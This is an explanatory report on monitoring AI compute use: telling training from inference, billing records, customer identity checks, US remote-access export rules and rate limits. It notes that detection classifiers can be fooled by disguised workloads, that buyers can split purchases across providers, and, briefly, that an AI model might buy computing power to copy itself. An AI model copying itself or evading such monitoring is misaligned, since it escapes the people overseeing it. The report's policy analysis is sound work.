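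These measurements still give only a customer's total, which may come from one job or fifty. The customer may also use several providers, each of which sees only part of the work. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A provider could then notice that a customer is computing fast enough to pass a threshold, even if the customer does most of the work elsewhere.

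### Telling inference from training

To tell how much of a customer's computation is inference, a provider also has to work out what kind of job the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification, and it relies on differences in how training and inference use the equipment.

Training and inference differ most clearly in their network traffic. A large training run links thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their updates to the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips. Separate groups of chips can answer separate requests, and little besides tokens goes in or out of each group. A training run also exchanges little data with the internet, while a model that serves the public receives requests all day.

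Inference and training also use memory differently. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. When it writes an answer, those units are idle much of the time while data is fetched from memory. Inference therefore alternates between high and low utilisation, whereas large training runs keep utilisation high and fairly steady. Training also rewrites the parameters in memory, although Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how a provider would monitor this.

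Chips in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, the data centre's power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that an operator could safely connect about 3% more equipment to the same power supply for training, because the peaks coincide, and about 21% more for inference.

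Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider record examples of known jobs on each type of cluster it rents out and train a classifier on them. Large customers would declare what they were doing, the provider would use the classifier to check their declarations, and staff would follow up unclear cases. The best result available in 2024 was 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of equipment, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

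Later experiments tested more directly whether training can be distinguished from other work. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Huawei Cloud that uses records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Chips that communicate belong to the same job, and each training step ends with a burst of traffic as they combine their updates. From one minute of data, the system identified every training job in the evaluation without access to customers' code. But Huawei built it to diagnose slow training jobs and used it on a training platform, so the result doesn't show how well it would recognise inference.

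In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three experiments have since reported figures of this kind. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs. Their classifier was also more than 99% accurate on a type of chip it had not been trained on, when nobody was disguising the work.

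Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable instead. They ran 17 open-weight models and found that training was easiest to recognise by the brief drop in power use when the chip updates the parameters. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but gave the classifier examples of only the declared work, which was inference and idling. The classifier then flagged anything else.

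| Experiment | Data | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, once a second | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy; mistook 3.1% of other work for training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current, five-second recordings | One H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Electric current, continuous | One H200, one small model | Caught all 188 periods of hidden training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

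These results are strong for customers who aren't hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against unfamiliar disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. Two of the three experiments used a single chip, while a provider would have to classify jobs across thousands.

The larger limit for overseeing inference is that these classifiers only detect whether a chip is training. If it isn't, the provider may conclude that the chip is running a model, but still doesn't know which model or for what purpose. Traffic patterns can reveal a little more. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), a classifier given only the encrypted traffic between a team of AI agents and a model identified the team's task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. However, it chose from a short list of known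 tasks, which a provider wouldn't have.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

During reinforcement learning, developers run inference to generate the model's attempts at each batch of tasks, often with the same software they use to serve customers. Only the parameter updates after each batch look like conventional training.

Generating the attempts usually takes most of the training time. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements of about 70% to over 90% of each training step. In their own tests, which used shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. The share grows as models reason for longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

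*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 chip-hours for the main reinforcement learning of two models, not counting failed attempts, and 327 for all their other training. Text generation took 81% to 87% of the time in the stage that used the most chip-hours. So roughly 1,400 of about 2,000 chip-hours, or 70%, went to generating text. A provider that classified the chips hour by hour could have recorded most of the project as inference. The share would be lower for a developer that also did its own pre-training, since this project started from existing models.

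Whether a cloud company can see the training part depends on how the developer arranges the chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of machines that adjusts the parameters and a larger group that generates attempts. A classifier that examined each machine separately might label the larger group as ordinary inference. The system in *CTRL* (2026) does both jobs on every chip at the same time, which would mix their signals. Gholipour and colleagues also describe a method that borrows idle chips from a customer service, so the same chip might serve the public in the afternoon and help train the next model at night.

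Because California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning as training, a provider relying on classification alone would report too little training and too much inference. It might miss a developer approaching the threshold, or mistake a training project for a large new service.

Reinforcement learning does leave clues. Gholipour and colleagues list several ways in which it differs from serving customers, and a provider could look for some of them:

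- The work arrives in large batches that the developer controls, and doesn't follow the public's daily habits.
- Chips that finish early may wait for the longest answers. In one case in *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.
- New parameters arrive after each update, whereas a public service can run the same model for months.

Jiang and colleagues' method of grouping chips that communicate might therefore connect the generating machines to the training machines. It would work less well if the developer rented the two sets of machines from different companies. Each update may also be small. In one system that Gholipour and colleagues describe, fewer than 2% of the parameters change at each step. None of the three experiments that measured chip readings or electric current included reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't apply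 to it.

### What a model host's records show

A company that sells access to a model can see what its chips are doing from its billing records, which describe each request. Ansari examined four such services, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and all four count several kinds of tokens separately.

Input and output token counts show how much the model read and wrote, and reasoning token counts show how much work it did before answering. Cache records show how much of the input the host could reuse from earlier requests instead of processing it again.

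Together, these numbers show what kind of use a customer makes of the model. Suppose two customers each generate 10 million output tokens:

| | Question-answering app | AI agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 400 |
| Output tokens per request | 500 | 25,000 |
| Reasoning tokens | Few | Most of the output |
| Input from the cache | Mainly the app's standing instructions | The agent's growing record of its work |

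A host could easily tell these customers apart, although their output takes about the same computation. It could also calculate that computation quite accurately, because it knows how many active parameters the model has. A regulator who had only the total number of tokens would overestimate the agent's compute, since much of the agent's input would come from the cache. But the host would have to read the text to tell an agent repairing a company's software from one breaking into it, because both could produce the same pattern.

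Hosts usually keep the text for a while. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days in its standard arrangement, according to Ansari. Some OpenAI customers can have their content excluded from these logs. The records also include the customer's account and, at some hosts, the region that handled the request. They don't identify the people using an app built on the model, and a person with accounts at several hosts appears as a separate, smaller customer at each one.

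Ansari describes a possible way to classify requests without reading them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a log of which parts of the network, called experts, a request used could show whether it involved coding, reasoning or recalling facts. None of the companies he examined offers such logs. The logs might not protect privacy much, because researchers cited by Gargiulo and Kulp reconstructed users' text from the same information.

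### Looking for unusual spikes

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could use software to flag customers who run unusual amounts of inference. They think this could work for activities that are prone to misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as searching code for security flaws.

It is hard to infer a customer's purpose from a spike alone, so Goemans and colleagues would combine it with a signal about content from an automated classifier that detects particular kinds of misuse, such as developing a pathogen. If a customer's use jumped and the classifier also flagged possible misuse, the company might be justified in inspecting selected logs. It would not inspect them if the activity matched the legitimate work of a customer whose identity it had verified.

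Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, and on a given day 1% show a spike and 1% set off the classifier. If the two signals were unrelated, only about ten customers would show both. In practice they are related, because a security firm testing its clients' software would use a lot of inference and write a lot about attacks. The exception for verified customers is meant for cases like this, so the proposal depends on hosts knowing who their customers are.

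Goemans and colleagues themselves doubt that misuse requires enough inference to stand out, or that it will in the future. A hacking attempt of 50 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests, would add less than 2% to a normal day's use by one of the Google customers that process more than a trillion tokens a year.

The same attempt would be easier to spot on a small account that usually handles a million tokens a day. But a programmer trying a coding agent for the first time could cause the same jump in token use. The signal will probably weaken as more people use agents for ordinary work and newer models need fewer tokens to reach the same result.

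The proposal is even weaker for customers who rent chips. The provider normally has no access to the content, and Goemans and colleagues say that checking it might require advances in confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to process data without showing it to the provider. A spike might not appear on the bill, because a customer who rents eight chips for a month pays the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The provider would have to notice a change in utilisation or power use.

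### Which harms leave a large footprint

The chance of noticing a harmful use depends on how much computation it takes compared with ordinary customers' work. The rough calculation below uses the 100-billion-parameter model and the 10% utilisation from the billing example. Its token counts are illustrative, except for 50 million, the limit AISI used.

| Activity | Tokens | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
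| One detailed answer about a dangerous pathogen | 5,000 | 10 seconds |
| One hacking attempt by an AI agent | 50 million | 28 hours |
| A million fraudulent conversations of 10,000 tokens each | 10 billion | 8 chips for a month |
| Searching 10,000 programs for flaws, at 50 million tokens each | 500 billion | 390 chips for a month |

These figures treat every token as output, so they are probably too high for agents, which read much more than they write.

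A host could not detect either the pathogen answer or the hacking attempt from any record of computing power. The hacking attempt uses only as much as renting one chip for a little over a day. The host could catch either one only from the text or from what it knew about the customer.

The search for flaws in 10,000 programs is closest to the case Goemans and colleagues have in mind. A provider would certainly notice a new customer renting 390 H100s, but many legitimate companies rent that many. The bill would look the same for a security firm and a criminal group. The provider would have reason to ask what the chips were for, but little means of checking the answer.

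Computing records are more informative when the concern is scale. An unknown company that serves a powerful model to tens of millions of people needs about 1,000 chips, the number in the earlier billing example. Running thousands of AI research agents around the clock also takes a lot of hardware. In both cases a regulator could start with the largest renters and ask what they are running.

Fraud can reach very many people with little computation. A million conversations would fit on eight chips, the number in a common type of AI server, so a compute provider would have no reason to notice them. A model host would be more likely to notice, because the conversations would probably all begin with the same instructions and the host would see the repetition in its cache records. But a company's customer-service chatbot would produce the same pattern, so the host would have to read the instructions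 to tell the two apart.

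## Should large buyers of computing power have to identify themselves?

Identity checks on customers who rent hundreds of AI chips would show a government who is running large AI services, which billing records and chip readings can't show alone. They would do little against someone who needs one chip for a day. The United States has required a narrow version of these checks since 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips and operators of data centres abroad must find out whether large customers belong to companies based in China or certain other countries.

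### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim designed their 2023 scheme to cover the training of AI models. A compute provider would check any customer whose project would use at least as much computation as training GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models at the time. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, and expected the threshold to affect only a handful of models and a few large providers. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

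The customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also have to name its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it) and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registers. It would ask in general terms what the computing power was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it.

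If the provider didn't know in advance how much computing power a customer would need, it would keep a running total of the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs would include a name on a sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed. A respectable laboratory could also make such a request, so the reports would give the government early notice of a possible jump in AI capabilities. The government could order a provider to pause or stop supplying a customer that broke the rules.

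### What would change for inference

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, but it would still cover some inference by accident, because a bill for chip-hours doesn't show what the chips were used for. A company renting 1,000 H100s to host models, and running them at their full rated speed, would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months without training anything. To exclude such companies, the provider would have to distinguish inference from training, which is difficult.

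The scheme also assumes that customers fall into two groups, with most far below the threshold and a few far above it. That is plausible for training, but inference customers probably cover the whole range. Google's, for example, range from individual developers to companies that use more than a trillion tokens a year, presumably with every size in between. Wherever a regulator set the threshold, some customers would be just below it and others would cross it simply because their business was growing.

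Customers also buy computing power differently for inference than for training. Egan and Heim expected providers to know about large training jobs beforehand, because the customer has to reserve thousands of chips and usually negotiates with a sales team. An inference service can rent more chips automatically when traffic rises and return them an hour later. A customer that rents 8,000 chips for three hours uses about as many chip-hours as one that rents 33 chips for a month. Only the first would be flagged under a threshold on the number of chips in use at once, but the two would count about equally under a threshold on total use.

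Cutting off access is also a harsher penalty for a live service than for a training run. A developer can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but a live service would go down for everyone who relies on it. Capping each new account until its owner has passed the checks would be more practical. Software could then buy computing power freely below the cap, and the provider would have to check customers only when they opened an account or asked for a higher limit.

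Someone would still have to answer for purchases made by software. Egan and Heim say in a footnote that an AI model might seek more computing power to copy itself, and that providers should make sure the buyer is a legitimate legal entity. The same requirement would work for ordinary AI agents, which could place orders through an account belonging to a person or company whose identity the provider had verified.

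The right threshold depends on what the checks are meant to find. The table assumes that an ordinary answer takes one second of H100 time, a rough figure from Epoch AI, and uses the illustrative workloads from the cloud monitoring discussion above.

| H100s rented at once | Ordinary answers per day | Activity large enough to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 700,000 | A million fraudulent conversations in a month |
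| 390 | 34 million | A month-long search of 10,000 programs for security flaws |
| 1,000 | 86 million | A chatbot service with tens of millions of users |

A threshold of eight chips would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories, so it seems more reasonable to begin full ownership checks at a few hundred chips. No threshold of this kind would catch a hacking attempt that takes 28 hours on one chip.

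Model hosts could set a threshold in tokens or spending, but this too could miss dangerous customers. AISI's hacking tests cost about $10 a run on average, so a customer could make roughly 100 such attempts before reaching a threshold of $1,000 a month. To guard against hacking, it makes more sense to require identification for access to the most capable models or functions, as some companies' access programmes do, whatever the customer spends.

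### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, to make it harder for hackers to rent American servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, published the proposal three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

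The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, providers would have to record every customer's identity, verify the identities of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers ran similar programmes. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) notes that the checks would resemble those US banks already carry out. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt some providers and restrict access for customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

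The identity checks would apply regardless of how much computing power a customer rented or whether it was used for training or inference. A second duty, to report foreign customers' AI work, would cover only the training of large models that could help with malicious cyber activity (Mondaq, 2024). If a foreign customer ran a downloaded open-weight model on thousands of rented chips, the provider would have to identify the customer but wouldn't have to report the work.

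Cost is a more serious objection to this proposal than to Egan and Heim's scheme, because the proposal covers purchases of any size. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), many companies would have to collect more information than they do now, including the identities of beneficial owners. A company would also have to establish which customers are foreign before it could limit its checks to them.

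Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to providers in countries with looser rules, so they want allies to adopt similar checks. They also expect a backlash if providers have to inspect customers' work, and compare this to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. Their scheme relies on orders, chip-hours and how the chips are connected, none of which requires access to a customer's code or data. It would still create files of owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which raises questions of data-protection law.

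Egan and Heim suggest combining the two schemes to limit the cost. Providers would do light checks on all cloud customers covered by the 2021 order and full checks on those above a high threshold. This would suit inference because a small customer would already have a verified account if its use suddenly grew.

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and the proposal created no duties by itself. The AI reports lost much of their basis when the government revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for them, but the identity checks rest on the older 2021 order. The department's November 2026 rule does not complete the proposal because it amends a different set of regulations.

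### The rule on remote access

For years, US law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the rental of the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

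A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited companies from supporting remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. They argued that a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas nobody can take back a chip after exporting it. They added that a ban would give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips or rent elsewhere.

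Later rules addressed remote access indirectly. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule told cloud companies to ask, in certain cases, whether a customer intended to export a model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced that rule. A year later, it set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other places.

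The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses rented computing power directly. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The government decides each application individually.

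The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters and data centres must investigate customers' direct and indirect owners. A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

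Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

If each answer took one H100 one second, 760 H100s could answer about 65 million ordinary questions a day. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, a typical figure for training, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier training run needs, but about enough for a company to run a large public AI service.

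The rule's opening summary mentions only training, but its detailed explanation refers to computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. The rule therefore covers inference, unlike the AI reports in the 2024 proposal.

| US measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill on remote use | Training and inference | Not enacted |
| 2024 proposal: identity checks | Training and inference on rented infrastructure | No final rule apparent |
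| 2024 proposal: AI reports | Training only | No final rule apparent |
| 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: questions to cloud customers | Export of models | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| January 2026 conditions on chip exports | Remote access, whatever the purpose | In effect |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Training and inference above about 760 H100s | In effect |

Because the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, data centres have to ask customers what they are doing as well as who they are. A provider can't easily tell from outside whether chips are running a video recommender or a language model, so it may have to rely largely on the customer's word.

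The rule is less clear about a Chinese company that buys answers from a model host instead of renting chips. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which might include such purchases. But the Wiley alert explains that the bureau has long allowed foreigners to use software hosted on a US server without treating this as an export, and that the new rule narrows this position without completely overturning it. If sales of model outputs remain outside the rule, a Chinese company could still buy a large amount of inference without renting chips.

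Serious misuse may also involve much less computing power. Goemans and colleagues report that in the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A rule for customers using hundreds of chips would probably not cover a group like this, and a check on chip rentals would identify only Anthropic.

The rule also selects customers by where their parent company is based, so a British or American company could run the same model on the same number of chips without needing a licence under the remote-access provision. That makes sense for an export control, but it doesn't achieve most of what Egan and Heim's scheme was meant to do. They wanted the government to know about domestic developers too, so that it could identify risks to public safety.

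### What banking suggests

Egan and Heim borrowed their scheme from banking. US banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US figure is nearly 180 times FinCEN's 2024 budget of $229 million.

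The cost of checking AI customers would depend mostly on how large a customer must be to require a check. Suppose for illustration that a full ownership check costs $1,000. Google could check its 500 largest cloud customers for $500,000, but checking all 9 million developers who use its models would cost $9 billion.

The benefits of banks' checks are harder to establish. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. The increase shows that penalties can make companies file reports, but not that the reports prevented much crime. In their account of banking, Egan and Heim do not estimate how much crime the reports prevented.

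Identity checks would probably catch less wrongdoing among buyers of computing power than among bank customers. A bank sees the amount of a payment and the accounts at both ends, while a compute provider sees only the amount and one customer. Investigators also have decades of experience with how criminals move money, but nobody has a comparable record of what dangerous inference looks like. Egan and Heim note that no established body polices access to cloud computing. After an attack, identity checks could still help investigators find out who rented a particular server.

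Banking also has an international system. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national intelligence units exchange information. Egan and Heim want something similar for computing power, and suggest that the United States could use access to its chips as leverage. The November 2026 rule already moves in that direction, since countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties that include import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

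### Splitting purchases and hiding the buyer

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers divided their money into smaller deposits. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Buyers of computing power could similarly split their purchases across several accounts or providers.

Splitting an order among providers is much easier for inference than for training, because the groups of chips don't have to work together. A customer who wanted 3,000 H100s could rent 600 from each of five companies and send each new question to whichever group had room. Each rental would be below the November rule's threshold, and the service would work almost as well as if all the chips were in one building.

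The rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. It is unclear whether five unrelated data centres would become linked because one customer divided its traffic among them. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, since the rule's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Ten customers renting 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if the data centre had to add them up. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify both points.

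Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, providers would share information about customers with each other. Providers may worry that sharing it with competitors would break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance. They point out that US authorities have already said companies can share information about cybersecurity threats. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. They could then add up how much computing power a shared customer was renting. But the method only works if the customer uses the same identity with both companies.

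Resellers create a different gap, because the provider knows the company that rents its chips but not that company's customers. The 2024 proposal would require US providers to ensure that foreign resellers check their customers. The November rule covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by putting another company between itself and a Chinese customer. Duties like these can apply even when computing time is resold through several companies, but they are harder to apply when the last company runs a model and sells only the answers. That company may have millions of users and no reason to know who owns the businesses that use the model or employ its users.

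A shell company can defeat both information-sharing and checks on resellers by misrepresenting who the buyer is. Chip licence requirements have depended on the buyer's ultimate parent company since 2023, and in May 2026 the government confirmed that this includes foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A company openly owned by a Chinese parent therefore can't avoid the requirements by registering in Singapore, but one with a hidden owner might.

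Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, due to begin in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to expose. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also proposed rewards for employees who report violations, penalties for providers that deliberately ignore the rules, and government spot checks. Spot checks are realistic if a regulator has only a few hundred large customers to examine. If the threshold were low enough to include every start-up that rents a server, inspectors would probably never visit most shell companies.

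## How do rate limits, usage tiers and restricted access work today?

Companies that sell access to AI models limit how much each customer can use, and some check customers' identities before offering them the most capable models. The limits stop one customer from taking too much of a company's capacity, but they work poorly against someone who uses many accounts. By Anthropic's count, five Chinese AI developers sent its Claude models about 190 million requests between March and July 2026, largely through false accounts, to collect material for training their own models.

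### How a rate limit works

Each customer organisation has an allowance of requests and tokens that refills at a steady rate. Each request uses some of the allowance, and when it runs out, the service returns an error and the customer has to wait. Anthropic's *Rate limits* calls this method a "token bucket", a name unrelated to the tokens that models read and write. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second, so a customer who sends all 60 at once may get errors.

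Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's use can grow. Its "ramp limit" caps use at a set amount above the customer's highest recent use per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar restriction and advises customers who send a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer could reach 40 million tokens a minute in two and a half hours.

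Customers move up usage tiers automatically. Anthropic bases the tier on a customer's usage history and account standing, while OpenAI bases it on how much credit they have bought. The table shows the limits in late 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models.

| Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
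|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Build ($5 bought) | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch ($100 bought) | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow ($500 bought) | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

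Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their rules. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000. By December, the lowest standard tier allowed 4,000 for the newest models, though a new customer may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits. OpenAI's top tier used to require $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days as a customer, according to an older OpenAI table that a forum user copied into *How to move up in Usage Tiers*. The current table lists a $500 requirement and no waiting period.

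### What a top-tier customer could use

A day has 1,440 minutes, so a Scale customer using Fable 5.2 at the full rate could process

- 4 million × 1,440 = 5.8 billion input tokens, and
- 800,000 × 1,440 = 1.15 billion output tokens.

The output would make 2.3 million answers of 500 tokens each. Epoch AI's rough figure is one second of H100 time per answer, so producing them would keep about 27 H100s busy all day. A Grow customer at OpenAI could process 57.6 billion tokens a day, input and output combined.

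Few customers could run at full speed for a month, because they would reach the spending cap first. If output cost $25 per million tokens (an illustrative price), the Scale customer would spend $28,800 a day on output alone and reach the $200,000 cap within a week. The Grow customer could run at full speed for 30 days only if tokens cost less than 12 cents per million on average.

The caps don't constrain the largest customers. Anthropic sets no monthly cap for organisations on its Custom tier, which agree on their limits with an account team. OpenAI's enterprise customers can buy capacity on top of their rate limits, according to the company's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*.

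A harmful operation can fit within the lowest request limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operators of a dating-app fraud, which the company uncovered in April 2026, used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas. These talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 117 a minute. One account on the lowest standard tier could now send that many requests a minute, although it might run out of tokens or money.

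A regulator couldn't have recognised the fraud from its volume or from any single conversation. The operators' instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

### What would have to change for public oversight?

The companies designed these limits mainly to run their businesses smoothly. OpenAI says it uses them to prevent misuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of misuse is flooding the service with requests to disrupt it, which has nothing to do with what the model is being used for. Anthropic also wants to prevent fraud and accidental overspending.

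To use the same systems, a regulator would first need limits tied to each customer rather than each account. Both companies apply limits to an organisation's account, so someone with ten accounts gets ten allowances, while all the users of an app with a million users share one. OpenAI advises application builders to set limits for individual users and to consider manually reviewing users who exceed them. A law could make this advice mandatory, at least for apps that give users broad access to a powerful model.

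The companies would also have to count tokens in the same way. Anthropic does not count most input that it can reuse from its cache. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% come from the cache. Anthropic counts the output tokens the model produces, while OpenAI's calculation takes account of the maximum the customer requested. Neither method considers the model's size, so neither measures inference compute.

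For oversight, reaching a limit would also need a different consequence. At present the customer waits, pays for a higher tier or asks for an exception. Instead, a customer that reached a very high limit could have to explain what it was doing, and the host could have to keep a record for a regulator to inspect. The ramp limit would be a useful starting point because the host already compares each customer's use with that customer's recent peak. This is close to the test for unusual spikes that Goemans and colleagues proposed, but the ramp limit only slows the customer down, and Anthropic exempts work submitted in batches.

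Ansari judges that companies already run the technology behind fifteen of his twenty mechanisms. But this rating means only that the technology is in commercial use, and he thinks it works only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill.

### Restricting who can use a model

Structured access means offering a model only through a service the developer controls, instead of releasing it for download, and setting conditions on who may use it and how. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes this as a way to let people use a model's safe abilities without gaining the dangerous ones. The developer would also have to stop users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reconstructing the model. OpenAI had already taken this approach in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API with a waiting list.

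By 2026, developers were selling different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A threshold based on training compute would treat the two as identical, even though Mythos would be much more useful to a hacker.

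OpenAI also has separate rules for which models a customer can use and how much they can use them. A customer who has bought $500 of credit gets the highest standard rate limits but may not get every model, because some have their own requirements. In 2025 the company began asking organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its advanced models through the API. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February 2026, gives verified security professionals wider use of its models for defensive work.

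The argument for trusted-user programmes is strongest where the same question could come from a legitimate scientist or someone planning an attack. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to study new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. An automated filter cannot reliably tell from the request which one the person intends to make. Blocking the request obstructs medical research, but allowing it may help someone make a weapon. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through such programmes. It adds that the host would need to keep some records, because an approved customer can still misuse the model.

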